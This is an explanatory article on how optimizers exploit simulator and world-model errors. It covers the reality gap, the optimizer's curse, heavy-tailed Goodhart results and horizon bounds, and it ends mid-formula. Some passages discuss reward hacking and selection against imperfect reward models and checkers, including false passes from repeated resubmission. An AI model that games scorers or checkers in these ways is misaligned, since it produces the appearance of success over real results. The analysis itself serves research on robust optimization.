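# When plans are checked in simulation: how optimizers exploit a simulator's errors

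## What does it mean to check a plan in a simulator, and how can an optimizer exploit it?

A simulator is a computer model that predicts what would happen if someone carried out a plan. Engineers, roboticists and AI developers use simulators to test plans before they build or move anything, because a simulated crash breaks nothing and a computer can run many trials in the time one real trial takes. A plan can be a list of actions, a controller for a robot, a program, or the shape of a wing. Instead of a person, an optimizer often produces the plan. An optimizer is any process that searches for plans with high scores, such as simulated evolution, reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), gradient search, or drawing many samples and keeping the best one.

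Every simulator has errors. An optimizer exploits a simulator when it selects a plan because one of those errors raised the plan's score.

### From a plan to a score

People write some simulators by hand, such as physics engines, which compute motion and contact from the equations of mechanics. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) describes a small hand-written simulator for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. It advanced the robot in steps of a tenth of a simulated second and traced ten rays outward from each infrared sensor. The researchers fitted its constants to measurements on the real robot. They included the distance from a sensor to an object but deliberately left out other details, such as the object's height.

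Other simulators, called world models, are learned from recordings of the real system and predict what follows from a state and an action. In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) fitted a world model to a real cart with a pendulum hanging from it. Their algorithm learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it after 17.5 seconds of experience with the hardware.

Either way, the check works the same. The computer starts from some state, works out what the plan does there, computes the next state, and repeats. One such run is a rollout, and the number of steps in it is the horizon. A plan that maps every situation to an action is a policy. At the end, code adds up a score, or a success check (code, a model or a person) decides whether the plan succeeded. The result is the simulated score. The true value is how well the same plan does in reality.

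Reinforcement learning researchers model the task as a Markov decision process, with sets of states and actions, a transition model T that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of a policy π is J(π), the expected sum of γ^t · r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10 steps when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) models the simulator and the real environment as two such processes that differ only in T. The simulated score and the true value therefore use the same formula with different transition models, and the sim-to-real gap is the difference in how the plan behaves under the two.

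### A locked door

Suppose a robot has to carry parcels from a loading bay to a laboratory. The simulator is a floor map plus a rule that the robot can cross open floor and pass through any door. The score is the length of the route, and shorter is better. The map has two errors. It shows an ordinary door in the storeroom where the real door is always locked, and it shows a solid wall where a glass passage joins the building's two wings.

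| Route | On the map | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| Through the storeroom door | 45 m | The robot stops at the lock |
| Through the glass passage | No way through | 70 m |
| Along the main corridor | 120 m | 120 m |

A shortest-path planner returns the storeroom route. The planner is working correctly, because that is the shortest route on the map. But the map omits the lock, and if it had been included, the planner would have returned the main corridor.

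The two mistakes make the map about equally inaccurate, but they have opposite effects on the search. The missing lock makes a useless route look excellent, so the search selects it. The phantom wall makes the best real route look impossible, so the search discards it and nobody ever sees it. If the map has a hundred mistakes, half of each kind, the chosen route may well pass through doors whose locks are missing from the map, but it cannot pass through a phantom wall.

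The difference grows later, because someone notices the robot standing in front of the storeroom door and corrects the map, while the phantom wall never causes such an incident. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) treats the general case, in which an operator runs whatever policy the simulator rates best. To learn about anything else, the operator has to accept losses from "departures", actions that the current policy does not recommend. The operator budgets for these losses using estimates from the same faulty simulator, and bears the real loss only when the departures run. According to the map, for example, sending the robot at a wall is a complete waste. Departures are not always worthwhile. In the paper's stocking example, when mistakes were expensive and the change in the world had reached few machines, data from the current policy were enough to find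 the new best action, and the exploring strategies did worse than leaving the old policy unchanged.

A simulator can be very inaccurate without causing this problem. If the map showed every distance a third too short, every simulated score would be wrong, but the planner would still choose correctly. The harm comes from errors that reverse the ranking of two plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines two transition models as exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if some policy π has a higher value than another policy π′ under one model and a lower value under the other. The storeroom and corridor routes are such a pair of policies.

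Roboticists encountered the asymmetry early. In *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1997), Atkeson had a robot arm learn to swing a pendulum upright by planning with a model learned from very few trials. He concluded that the planning process "seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost". His planner failed when he made it follow the learned model too strictly, and learning failed when he let the planner ignore the model altogether.

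Experiments on a four-legged robot give cleaner evidence. In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) report that when their team moved the best simulated gait to the real robot, its score changed by more than 100%. When the algorithm also selected high-scoring gaits for predicted agreement with the real robot, their scores changed by less than 10%. This evidence comes from only one robot, and the paper summarizes the earlier experiments in a single sentence. Still, the way of choosing the gait made such a large difference that it is hard to attribute the whole gap to the physics engine.

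### Bad objectives and random noise

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and wanted them to walk. He scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which added a somersault to travel further. Peter Krcah later had the same problem twice when he evolved creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height of the centre of gravity, and some creatures were static towers. He then scored the height gained by whichever block started lowest, and got a creature with a heavy head on a long pole that kicked its foot into the air as it toppled.

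None of this requires a simulator error, since a real tower of blocks would fall too. Sims had rewarded speed, and falling is fast. He fixed the problem by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began, without changing the physics. One way to tell a faulty objective from a faulty simulator is to imagine running the plan for real. The objective is at fault if the plan does what it did in simulation and nobody wants the result, while the simulator is at fault if the plan does something else. If the map had been perfect and the shortest route had run through an operating theatre, the fault would have been in scoring routes by length alone.

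*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes the same distinction formally. It defines reward hacking, the usual name for gaming a bad objective, using two reward functions in one environment, and model exploitation using two transition models for one task. It proves that one can always redescribe model exploitation as reward hacking by constructing a suitable second reward function, though the reverse does not always work. This may be partly why people treat the two as the same problem. They still need different fixes, since a better objective would not have opened the door in the storeroom example.

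Random noise is a separate matter again. Suppose people wander through the simulated corridor and get in the robot's way, so that the same route takes a slightly different time on each rollout. Averaging over more rollouts shrinks that variation. It does nothing about the storeroom door, which stands open in every rollout. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), on choosing among many generated answers with an imperfect checker, makes the corresponding point that repeated checks of one candidate are not independent of each other. (Noise can mislead too, once someone picks the highest of many noisy scores, but more rollouts help with that.)

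### Searching against a simulator and checking once

Now suppose a porter who has carried parcels in the building for years proposes the main corridor, and a colleague measures it on the map as 120 m, which is correct. The missing lock doesn't affect the result, because the porter chose the route without the map. The error could have done harm only if the porter had happened to choose the storeroom route.

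An optimizer has no such protection, because it uses the simulator's scores to choose its plan and runs a great many evaluations. According to Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, a typical evolutionary robotics experiment runs millions.

Repeatedly rejecting the porter's routes can remove the porter's protection, even if nobody decides to run a search. Suppose the building manager rejects any route over 100 m and tells the porter to try again. The porter tries several routes, including one through the glass passage, which is short enough but gets rejected because the map shows a wall there. Only the route through the storeroom passes the check, so the porter ends up with the same plan as the shortest-path planner without having optimized anything.

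*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives a bound on the harm from blind resubmission. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong candidate with probability f, and someone makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted candidates at random. Their success rate falls short of what they would get with a checker that never accepts a wrong candidate, but is otherwise the same, by at most N times the average f. If f is 1%, the loss is at most one percentage point for one attempt and ten points for ten attempts. At a hundred attempts the bound reaches 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. If every candidate is bad, resubmission can only produce false passes. With f at 5%, at least one of fifty independent bad plans passes 92% of the time.

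A pass on the eighth try deserves less trust than a pass on the first, even when the attempts are blind and don't use the results of earlier ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined programs that had to pass unit tests and found that the false-positive rate rises with the number of attempts. It explains the rise by which tasks are left. A few attempts are enough to produce a pass on the easy tasks, so the hard ones remain, and a pass on those is more likely to be false.

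Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the effect on mathematics answers. They had human experts re-mark answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts judged 28% wrong among answers found within two attempts, 35% among those found in three to four, and 49% among those found in five to eight. Two language models that also re-marked the answers caught far fewer errors, judging 24.4% and 12.6% of the last group wrong. These percentages will not carry over to simulated plans. But the attempts were made without knowing why earlier ones had failed, and a planner that is given this information would presumably find the checker's mistakes sooner.

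One partial safeguard is to test the chosen plan in a held-out simulator, a second simulator that the optimizer never used to score plans. If the second simulator was built separately, it probably won't have the same error that the plan exploits. But if its rejections are fed back to the planner, it is no longer held out, because the optimizer is then selecting for plans that pass both simulators.

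### Where the names come from

The term *reality gap* comes from evolutionary robotics, which breeds robot controllers by simulated evolution. Jakobi and colleagues used it in the title of a 1995 paper. They reported that the Khepera robot behaved almost identically in simulation and in reality when the simulation contained a realistic amount of noise. They were more hopeful than the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom they quoted, and who thought it nearly certain that programs that work well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) defines the term as the difference in performance between simulation and the real device. It covers every such difference, whether or not a search contributed to it.

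The term *model bias* applies to learned models. Deisenroth and Rasmussen, who cite papers from 1997 for it, use it to mean the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the real system closely enough. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) explains more exactly that model bias typically arises when someone picks one of the many models that could plausibly have produced the data and treats it as certainly correct. Away from the data, such a model's predictions are close to arbitrary but are still made with full confidence.

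*Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) gives an early example. The task was to move a simulated cart quickly to a target without dropping the pole balanced on it. A policy computed from 50 data points assumed the learned model was right. It worked from a starting distance of 12 units but crashed from farther away, because the model's best path ran far from the data. A cautious version that allowed for the model's uncertainty started from 17 units and never dropped the pole.

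The term *model exploitation* is newer and has no single origin. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, it became established after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. The paper also cites Schneider for an earlier use of "exploit", but Schneider's title refers to exploiting the model's uncertainty estimates, which is nearly the opposite idea.

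*Simulation optimization bias* is the most mathematical of the four. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to robots trained on n randomly drawn versions of a simulator, and tie it to a quantity that optimization researchers had worked with since the 1990s. If Ĵ is a policy's average score over the n versions and J is its expected score over all possible versions, the bias is E[max Ĵ] − max J, which is the expected best score on the sample minus the best expected score over all versions. They show that the bias is never negative, even when the errors in the simulator's settings average out to zero.

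## Why does picking the best-scoring plan pick out the simulator's errors?

The storeroom door was a single error that happened to lie on the shortest route. In most searches nobody can point to a door like that. The optimizer scores thousands of plans, and the simulator is a little wrong about each of them, too generous to some and too harsh to others. Write a plan's simulated score as

S = V + X

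where V is its true value and X is the simulator's error on that plan. For any one plan X is a fixed number. It is random only in the sense that someone who draws a plan blindly doesn't know which error comes with it.

The winner, the plan with the highest score, scored at least as high as the plan that really is best, and it is worth at most as much. So the simulator's error (score minus true value) is at least as large for the winner as for the best plan. If the error on the best plan averages zero over many such searches, the winner's error must average zero or more. It averages more than zero if errors sometimes change which plan wins. This holds whether or not the errors follow a bell curve, and however the errors on different plans are related.

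Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They showed that when decision analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest, the recommended option should turn out worse than estimated on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the average shortfall for a choice among three options. It is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error when the three are equally good, 0.54 when their true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. (The original paper had 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in its simulation.) The simulation optimization bias that Muratore and colleagues studied in robot training is a version of the same effect.

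### How much of the winning score is real

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected true value of a plan that scored s is

s × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

A plan's score is the sum of its true value and the simulator's error, and on average each contributes to a high score in proportion to its variance across plans. If the two variances are equal, on average half of a high score is error.

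The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With a value spread (standard deviation) of 1, the best of 1,000 plans therefore comes out as follows.

| Error spread | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

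The winning plan from the least accurate simulator has the highest simulated score but performs worst in reality. An engineer who chose the simulator whose winning plan scored highest would therefore choose the least accurate one.

Even in the bottom row, selection helps, since the winner has a true value of 1.45 and a plan drawn at random averages 0. More search also helps, but slowly. With an error spread of 2, going from 1,000 plans to 100,000 raises the winner's score from 7.2 to 9.8 and its true value from 1.4 to 2.0. Halving the simulator's error while staying at 1,000 plans raises the true value to 2.3, a larger gain than from searching a hundred times as many plans.

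This also makes the best simulated score a poor way to compare two optimizers. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of H independent normal errors grows roughly as √(2 log H). It also simulates benchmark comparisons between two equally good systems that had searched libraries of different sizes. When each system reported its best score on the data it had used for choosing, the one with the larger library won 71–88% of the time.

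Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the shrinkage formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small set of questions. The formula predicts what fraction of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. To estimate each candidate's true value, they also scored it on 600 held-out questions. With only 16 questions for selection, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real. Across nine settings, the formula's predictions were off by 0.064 on average when it assumed a normal distribution of effects, and by 0.034 when it used the actual distribution. The normal version overestimated the real fraction where a few rewrites had extreme effects. The scoring errors in this study came from small samples, not from wrong physics as in a simulator, but the same arithmetic applies.

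Hu and Tang's model also separates out the error that all candidates share. This error does not change the ranking, as with the map that shows every distance a third too short, so var(X) should count only the error that differs between plans.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate before comparing plans, using a prior belief about how much true values vary. If the simulator is equally reliable on all plans, this corrects the expected value but leaves the choice unchanged, because every score shrinks by the same factor. If reliability differs, the choice can change. For example, if true values have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, a plan that scores 5 where the error spread is 2 has an expected true value of 1.0, while a plan that scores 2 where the error spread is 0.5 has an expected true value of 1.6. The second plan is therefore the better choice, but finding this out requires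 knowing the error spreads.

### One bug that few plans hit

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. Software bugs, however, often leave most plans' scores unchanged and raise a few enormously. Suppose a simulator is perfect except for one bug, which adds 20 to the score of one plan in 10,000. True values again have a spread of 1.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner hits the bug | Winner's average true value | The same without the bug |
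|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 2.5 | 4.9 |

Among 100,000 candidates, about ten hit the bug. All ten outscore every other plan, so the search chooses from those ten, and the best of ten random plans is worth about 1.5. That is worse than the plan found by the first search, which was a thousand times smaller.

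The true value recovers in the last row because the bug adds the same 20 to every plan that hits it, so a very large search starts to choose among those plans by true value. A million candidates then do as well as a hundred would have done without the bug. This recovery disappears if plans that hit the bug fail in reality. If such a plan still scores about 20 but breaks the robot, for a true value of −5, the average winner is worth about 2.4 with 100 candidates and −5 with 100,000, and further search does not raise it.

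Ordinary validation would probably miss this. The bug raises the average score by only 0.002, and a test on 1,000 randomly chosen plans has a 90% chance of including none that trigger it. Someone who put the error's standard deviation of 0.2 into the formula for normally distributed errors would conclude that 96% of any winning score is real.

This happens on a large scale in drug discovery, where chemists use docking programs to rank libraries of candidate molecules. These programs calculate how well a molecule fits into a protein. According to *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, scores keep improving as the libraries grow, but simulations and experimental results suggest that the very top ranks contain more and more artifacts, molecules that score well only because of a weakness in the scoring function. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports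 that artifacts can come to dominate the hit lists. In that study, rescoring the top molecules with different methods of calculating binding, in effect a held-out simulator, moved high-ranking non-binders down the list for nine proteins.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result. Their subject is reward models, which are learned scorers of a language model's answers, but the mathematics applies to any score of the form V + X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For a theorem about choosing plans whose score exceeds a threshold t, they assume that

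- V and X are independent,
- V has a finite mean,
- X is subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed, and
- large values of V are much rarer than equally large errors. (The tail of V, multiplied by t^p for some p above 1, must still vanish relative to the tail of X.)

Then, as t rises, the expected true value of a plan that scores above t approaches the average over all plans. In the limit, choosing a plan for its very high score is no better than picking one at random. With tails like these, an enormous score most likely comes from one enormous error plus an unremarkable true value. Moderate contributions from both are much less likely.

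Under the companion theorem, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises if the error is independent of value, the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, and value has no upper limit. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* summarizes the light-tailed case as "you can go full speed ahead".

That advice depends heavily on the assumptions, and no real robot or wing has unlimited value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a case where the true value lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. In that case, selecting harder raises the true value up to a point, after which only the scores keep rising.

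The assumption that the simulator's errors are independent of a plan's true value is the bigger worry. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the simulator is exactly right about very good and very bad plans but makes normal errors, with variance 4, on mediocre plans whose true value lies between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. Yet the highest scores all come from mediocre plans, because an error of 6 on a mediocre plan is far more common than a true value of 6. As selection gets stronger, the true value of the selected plans approaches a limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it is actually 1, which is still within the mediocre range.

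El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when errors follow a power law, score and value can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. They derive a rough limit on how selective one should be. If score and value have a correlation of 0.9 over all plans, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same rule, an optimizer that keeps one plan in 1,000 would need 0.9999995. It isn't known whether any particular physics engine's errors have tails this heavy, so these figures are better read as a warning that a high overall correlation may not hold among the top scorers.

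### Directed search finds bugs sooner

So far the optimizer has drawn plans blindly and kept the best. Evolution, gradient search and reinforcement learning use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which can make a rare bug easy to find.

Suppose a plan consists of 13 yes-or-no choices, and only one combination gets the full benefit of a bug. Random sampling hits that combination on average once in 8,192 draws. But suppose each correct choice adds a little to the score, as when a simulated foot gains slightly more push the deeper it sinks into the floor. An optimizer that flips one choice at a time and keeps every flip that raises the score then finds the combination in 14 evaluations. If the bug adds nothing to the score until all 13 choices are right, the optimizer has no such advantage.

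Kwa and colleagues saw the difference when they looked for extreme scores. They sampled tens of thousands of texts, but because sampling is "inefficient at probing the extreme tail", they also ran a search that altered texts step by step to raise the reward. The best text it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under their baseline language model, so ordinary sampling from that model would produce it about once in 10^582 draws. Its reward was not extreme (2.24, against an average of 0.33), so the search had not found a major bug, but no realistic amount of sampling would have tested the reward model on that text.

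Directed search also changes which errors matter. Engineers usually check or fit a simulator on familiar plans. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how selection pressure moves a search away from the region where a fitted relationship is accurate, until the relationship collapses. The spread of errors measured on familiar plans can therefore be much too small an estimate for the winning plan. Planning over many steps makes this worse, because an early error can carry the rest of the plan into unfamiliar states.

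### Repetition cures noise but not simulator error

Sampling noise produces the same curse and is easy to confuse with simulator error. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, had an AI agent try to improve a robot policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and measured each version's success rate over 100 episodes. The version recorded as best had scored 63%, but it succeeded in only 56.5% of 1,200 repeat episodes. In a Monte Carlo study of that set-up, the best of 27 such measurements overstated the policy's success rate by 9.8 percentage points. A direct calculation gives about the same figure. At a true success rate of 56.5%, a 100-episode measurement has a standard error of 5.0 points, and the highest of 27 normal draws averages 2.0 standard errors above the mean, or about 10 points. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for simulated household robots, avoids the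 problem by reporting the average of each training run's last five saved policies instead of the best of about twenty.

Running four times as many episodes halves this kind of noise. But all 1,200 of Yu's episodes ran in the same simulator, so any flaw in its physics was present in every one, like the open storeroom door.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with no noise. An outcome rises in a straight line as a dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited, perfectly measured data fits a straight line through the origin. The line is very accurate, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum outcome, but it keeps rising, so the optimizer picks a dose of 1. The model predicts 99.5% of the maximum there, and the true outcome is zero. Fitting a second model to fresh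 data doesn't expose the mistake, because the second line is identical to the first. Likewise, testing a plan in a held-out simulator wouldn't expose a flaw that it shares with the original.

The same paper has a more realistic example, a simulated programme that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment. The researchers built it so that no assignment could beat a random one. Standard methods, which use predictive models both to optimize assignments and to evaluate them, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven decisions, 53 evaluated them with a predictive model, and 35 of those used the same model to choose the decisions.

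### When selection still helps

Picking the best-scoring plan helps most when the plans differ widely in true value and the simulator's errors differ little between them. If the plans are nearly equal, picking one over another gains little, and the simulator's errors determine which one scores best. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) seems to report such a case. It tested whether a robot does better when it uses a learned value estimate to pick among several candidate actions. The outcome varied between candidates or repeats in only 48 of 263 starting situations, and picking by the learned estimate did 1.66 percentage points worse than picking at random.

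Small differences in value can't fully explain that result. At worst, an error that is independent of true value makes selection no better than random on average. If the deficit is real (the confidence intervals exclude zero), the estimate must have tended to score the worse candidates higher.

Stopping the search early is another option. In the bug example, the winning plan's average real performance peaks at about 1,000 candidates, or at about 400 if hitting the bug breaks the robot. But to calculate those numbers, an engineer would have to know how rare the bug is and how much harm it does, and an engineer who knew that much would normally just fix it.

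## Can a simulator be accurate enough that no planner can exploit it?

Engineers can make a simulator accurate enough for choosing from a short list of clearly different plans. If the true values of any two plans on the list are at least 10 points apart, and every simulated score is less than 5 points off, the simulator ranks the whole list correctly. But a planner that can adjust its plan by any amount can find two plans with almost the same true value, and a very small error is enough to put them in the wrong order. Better accuracy then only limits how much true value the planner can lose by choosing the worse plan, and this limit grows quickly as plans get longer.

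### How small errors grow with the horizon

The *simulation lemma* limits how far a policy's simulated score can be from its true value when every single step of the simulation is nearly right. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the first version. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a more convenient modern form. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the simulator gets them right. Let δ be the largest error in its next-state probabilities, so that for any state and action, no event at the next step has a simulated probability more than δ away from the true one. Writing h for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), every policy satisfies

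|simulated score − true value| ≤ δ × h × (h − 1).

One wrong step can lose the policy about h points, roughly all it can still earn, and it can go wrong at any of about h steps. The bound therefore grows roughly as h², so a horizon ten times as long makes it about a hundred times looser.

Suppose a robot earns one point per step until it breaks down for good. It has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, which the simulator omits. With an effective horizon of 100, the robot's expected score is 100 in the simulator and 50.3 in reality. The lemma bounds the error at 99, about twice the actual error. At a horizon of 1,000, the bound is 9,990, although no policy can earn more than 1,000.

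Lobel and Parr explain the excess. The usual proof adds a fresh δ at every step, as if a robot that had already broken down could break down again. They instead tracked how much probability the simulated and real runs still have in common, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. This gives

|simulated score − true value| ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

Nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions, because the breakdown example reaches it exactly. For δ = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows.

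| Effective horizon | Most a policy can earn | Older bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The tight bound also limits how much a planner can lose. At worst, the simulator underrates the truly best policy by the full bound and overrates the policy the planner picks by the same amount, so the loss is at most twice the bound. At a horizon of 10, that is 1.7 points out of 10.

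Kearns and Singh's original lemma required far more accuracy. Each transition probability had to be within roughly (ε/(N·T·G))² of its true value, where ε is the tolerated error in value, N the number of states, T the number of steps and G the most a policy can earn. With 1,000 states, ten steps and a tolerance of one point, that is about one part in ten billion, ignoring constants. This was enough for their purpose, which was to show that the experience a learner needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

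### Why some pair of policies comes out in the wrong order

A planner doesn't need correct scores if the plans are ranked in the right order, as with the map that shows every distance a third too short. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines when an inaccurate model can still rank policies correctly. As before, two transition models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper calls them *equivalent* if they rank every pair the same way, ties included, and calls a model *trivial* if every policy has the same value under it. The main theorem is that two models are exploitable if neither is trivial and they are not equivalent, provided that the set of policies contains some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it.

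Under these definitions, the theorem implies that on a rich policy set, a simulator that ranks any policy above another either reproduces the true order completely or reverses some pair. An engineer who leaves out details therefore can't build a coarse simulator that ties some policies that truly differ but ranks all the others correctly, unless it ties every policy.

The proof starts from the fact that, in any problem with finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a rational function (a ratio of polynomials) of its action probabilities. This is because the values of the states solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on those probabilities. For example, suppose the robot takes the right ramp with probability p at each step and the left ramp otherwise. In reality only the right ramp carries the 1% breakdown risk, and in the simulator only the left one does.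 With an effective horizon of 101, the true value is 101/(1 + p) and the simulated score is 101/(2 − p).

In the ramp example, the true value slopes down as p rises and the simulated score slopes up, so any two choices of p come out in opposite orders. A policy for many states has many probabilities to adjust, so each slope becomes a gradient, the direction in which value rises fastest. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some small adjustment raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. Taking small steps forwards and backwards along that adjustment then gives a reversed pair.

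The remaining case is that the gradients agree throughout the policy set. If the gradients of two rational functions agree throughout even a tiny region, they agree everywhere, which is not true of smooth functions in general. The two models would then rank all policies identically, making them equivalent, which the theorem excludes.

Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't prevent exploitation, because even a tiny region of policies is enough to allow it. The policies within any positive margin of the optimum include such a region, and so do the nearly deterministic policies.

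The theorem doesn't imply that an optimizer ends up with the worse policy of a reversed pair. If the building map reversed two routes that were both longer than the main corridor, the planner would take the corridor anyway. The result for near-optimal policies is also less alarming than it sounds. If two policies are both truly within 0.01 points of the best, swapping them costs at most 0.01 points. (That reassurance fails if "near-optimal" means near the top by simulated score, since the storeroom route was at the very top.)

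The theorem also doesn't cover finite sets of policies, such as a shortlist. The paper finds no general guarantee for these sets. Its counterexample is a set of three policies that every possible simulator ranks correctly, because one earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and the third falls in between. The paper leaves open which conditions make a finite set safe. It also leaves continuous states and actions to future work, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the usual mathematical description of a robot arm or a wing.

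### How far ahead a planner can look

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, the same paper defines a weaker condition. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair in opposite orders and each model puts the two policies more than ε points apart. For that to happen, the models must differ by more than ε on the value of at least one of the two policies. If Lobel and Parr's bound is at most ε, it can't happen. Solving for the horizon gives the *safe horizon*

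H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, so a per-step error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101.

| Tolerance ε | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.0001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 32 | 317 |
| 1 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 5 | 25 | 227 | 2,239 |

At a tenth of a second per step, as in the Khepera simulator, 11 steps last about a second. Planning ten times further ahead requires a simulator a hundred times as accurate. The requirement is this strict partly because the tolerance is a fixed number of points. One point is 9% of what a policy can earn over 11 steps but only 1% over 101. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the most a policy can earn, the same bound allows 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and 1,112 at δ = 0.0001.

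The safe horizon guarantees only that the planner's loss stays within 2ε, so "safe" is a slightly generous name. Suppose that one plan never breaks the robot, another breaks it with a 2% chance per step, and the simulator gives both a 1% chance. Every simulated probability is within 0.01 of the truth, and the two plans tie in simulation. At a horizon of 11, the first is actually worth 11 points and the second 9.2. A planner that picks the second loses 1.8 points, even though the models are not 1-exploitable.

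But actual reversals can be much smaller than the bound. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the two in some three-state examples at an effective horizon of 10, using policies with the same action probabilities in every state. One pair of models with δ = 0.81 was exploitable only up to 0.66 points, although the bound allowed 8.79. Another pair was more accurate by this measure, with δ = 0.64, but was exploitable up to 4.35 points, so δ alone is a poor guide to how badly a planner will do.

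δ can be useless for physics engines. If an engine without random noise predicts that a wheel will stop one micrometre from where it really stops, the predicted state has a simulated probability of 1 and a true probability of 0, so δ = 1. The safe horizon for a one-point tolerance is then two steps, even though an error of one micrometre rarely matters. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model with δ = 1 can still give every policy exactly the right value. It also proves that an arbitrarily small transition error can reverse a planner's ranking of two actions.

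Their alternative is to judge one comparison at a time. A planner replaces a reference policy with a new one only if the new one's predicted advantage exceeds the combined error bounds on the two scores. This rule also works with continuous states, but the bounds still grow with the square of the number of steps. If every transition can be off by 0.01 and nothing more is known, a new ten-step plan has to lead by more than 0.9 points out of 10, and a hundred-step plan by more than 99 out of 100, which almost no plan could do. An engineer who wants to approve long plans this way needs error estimates specific to the two plans being compared.

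### Planning less far ahead when data are scarce

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied limiting the planning horizon as a protection against overfitting in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They showed that the number of policies that could be optimal for some transition model grows with the horizon. Only one policy can be optimal (barring ties) when the planner looks one step ahead, while almost every policy could be at long horizons. A planner with a long horizon therefore chooses among more candidates, and more of them can be selected because of an error in the model.

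For rewards of at most 1, they bound the planner's loss by the sum of two terms:

(h_true − h) + 2h² × √(log(2·S·A·Π/q) / 2n).

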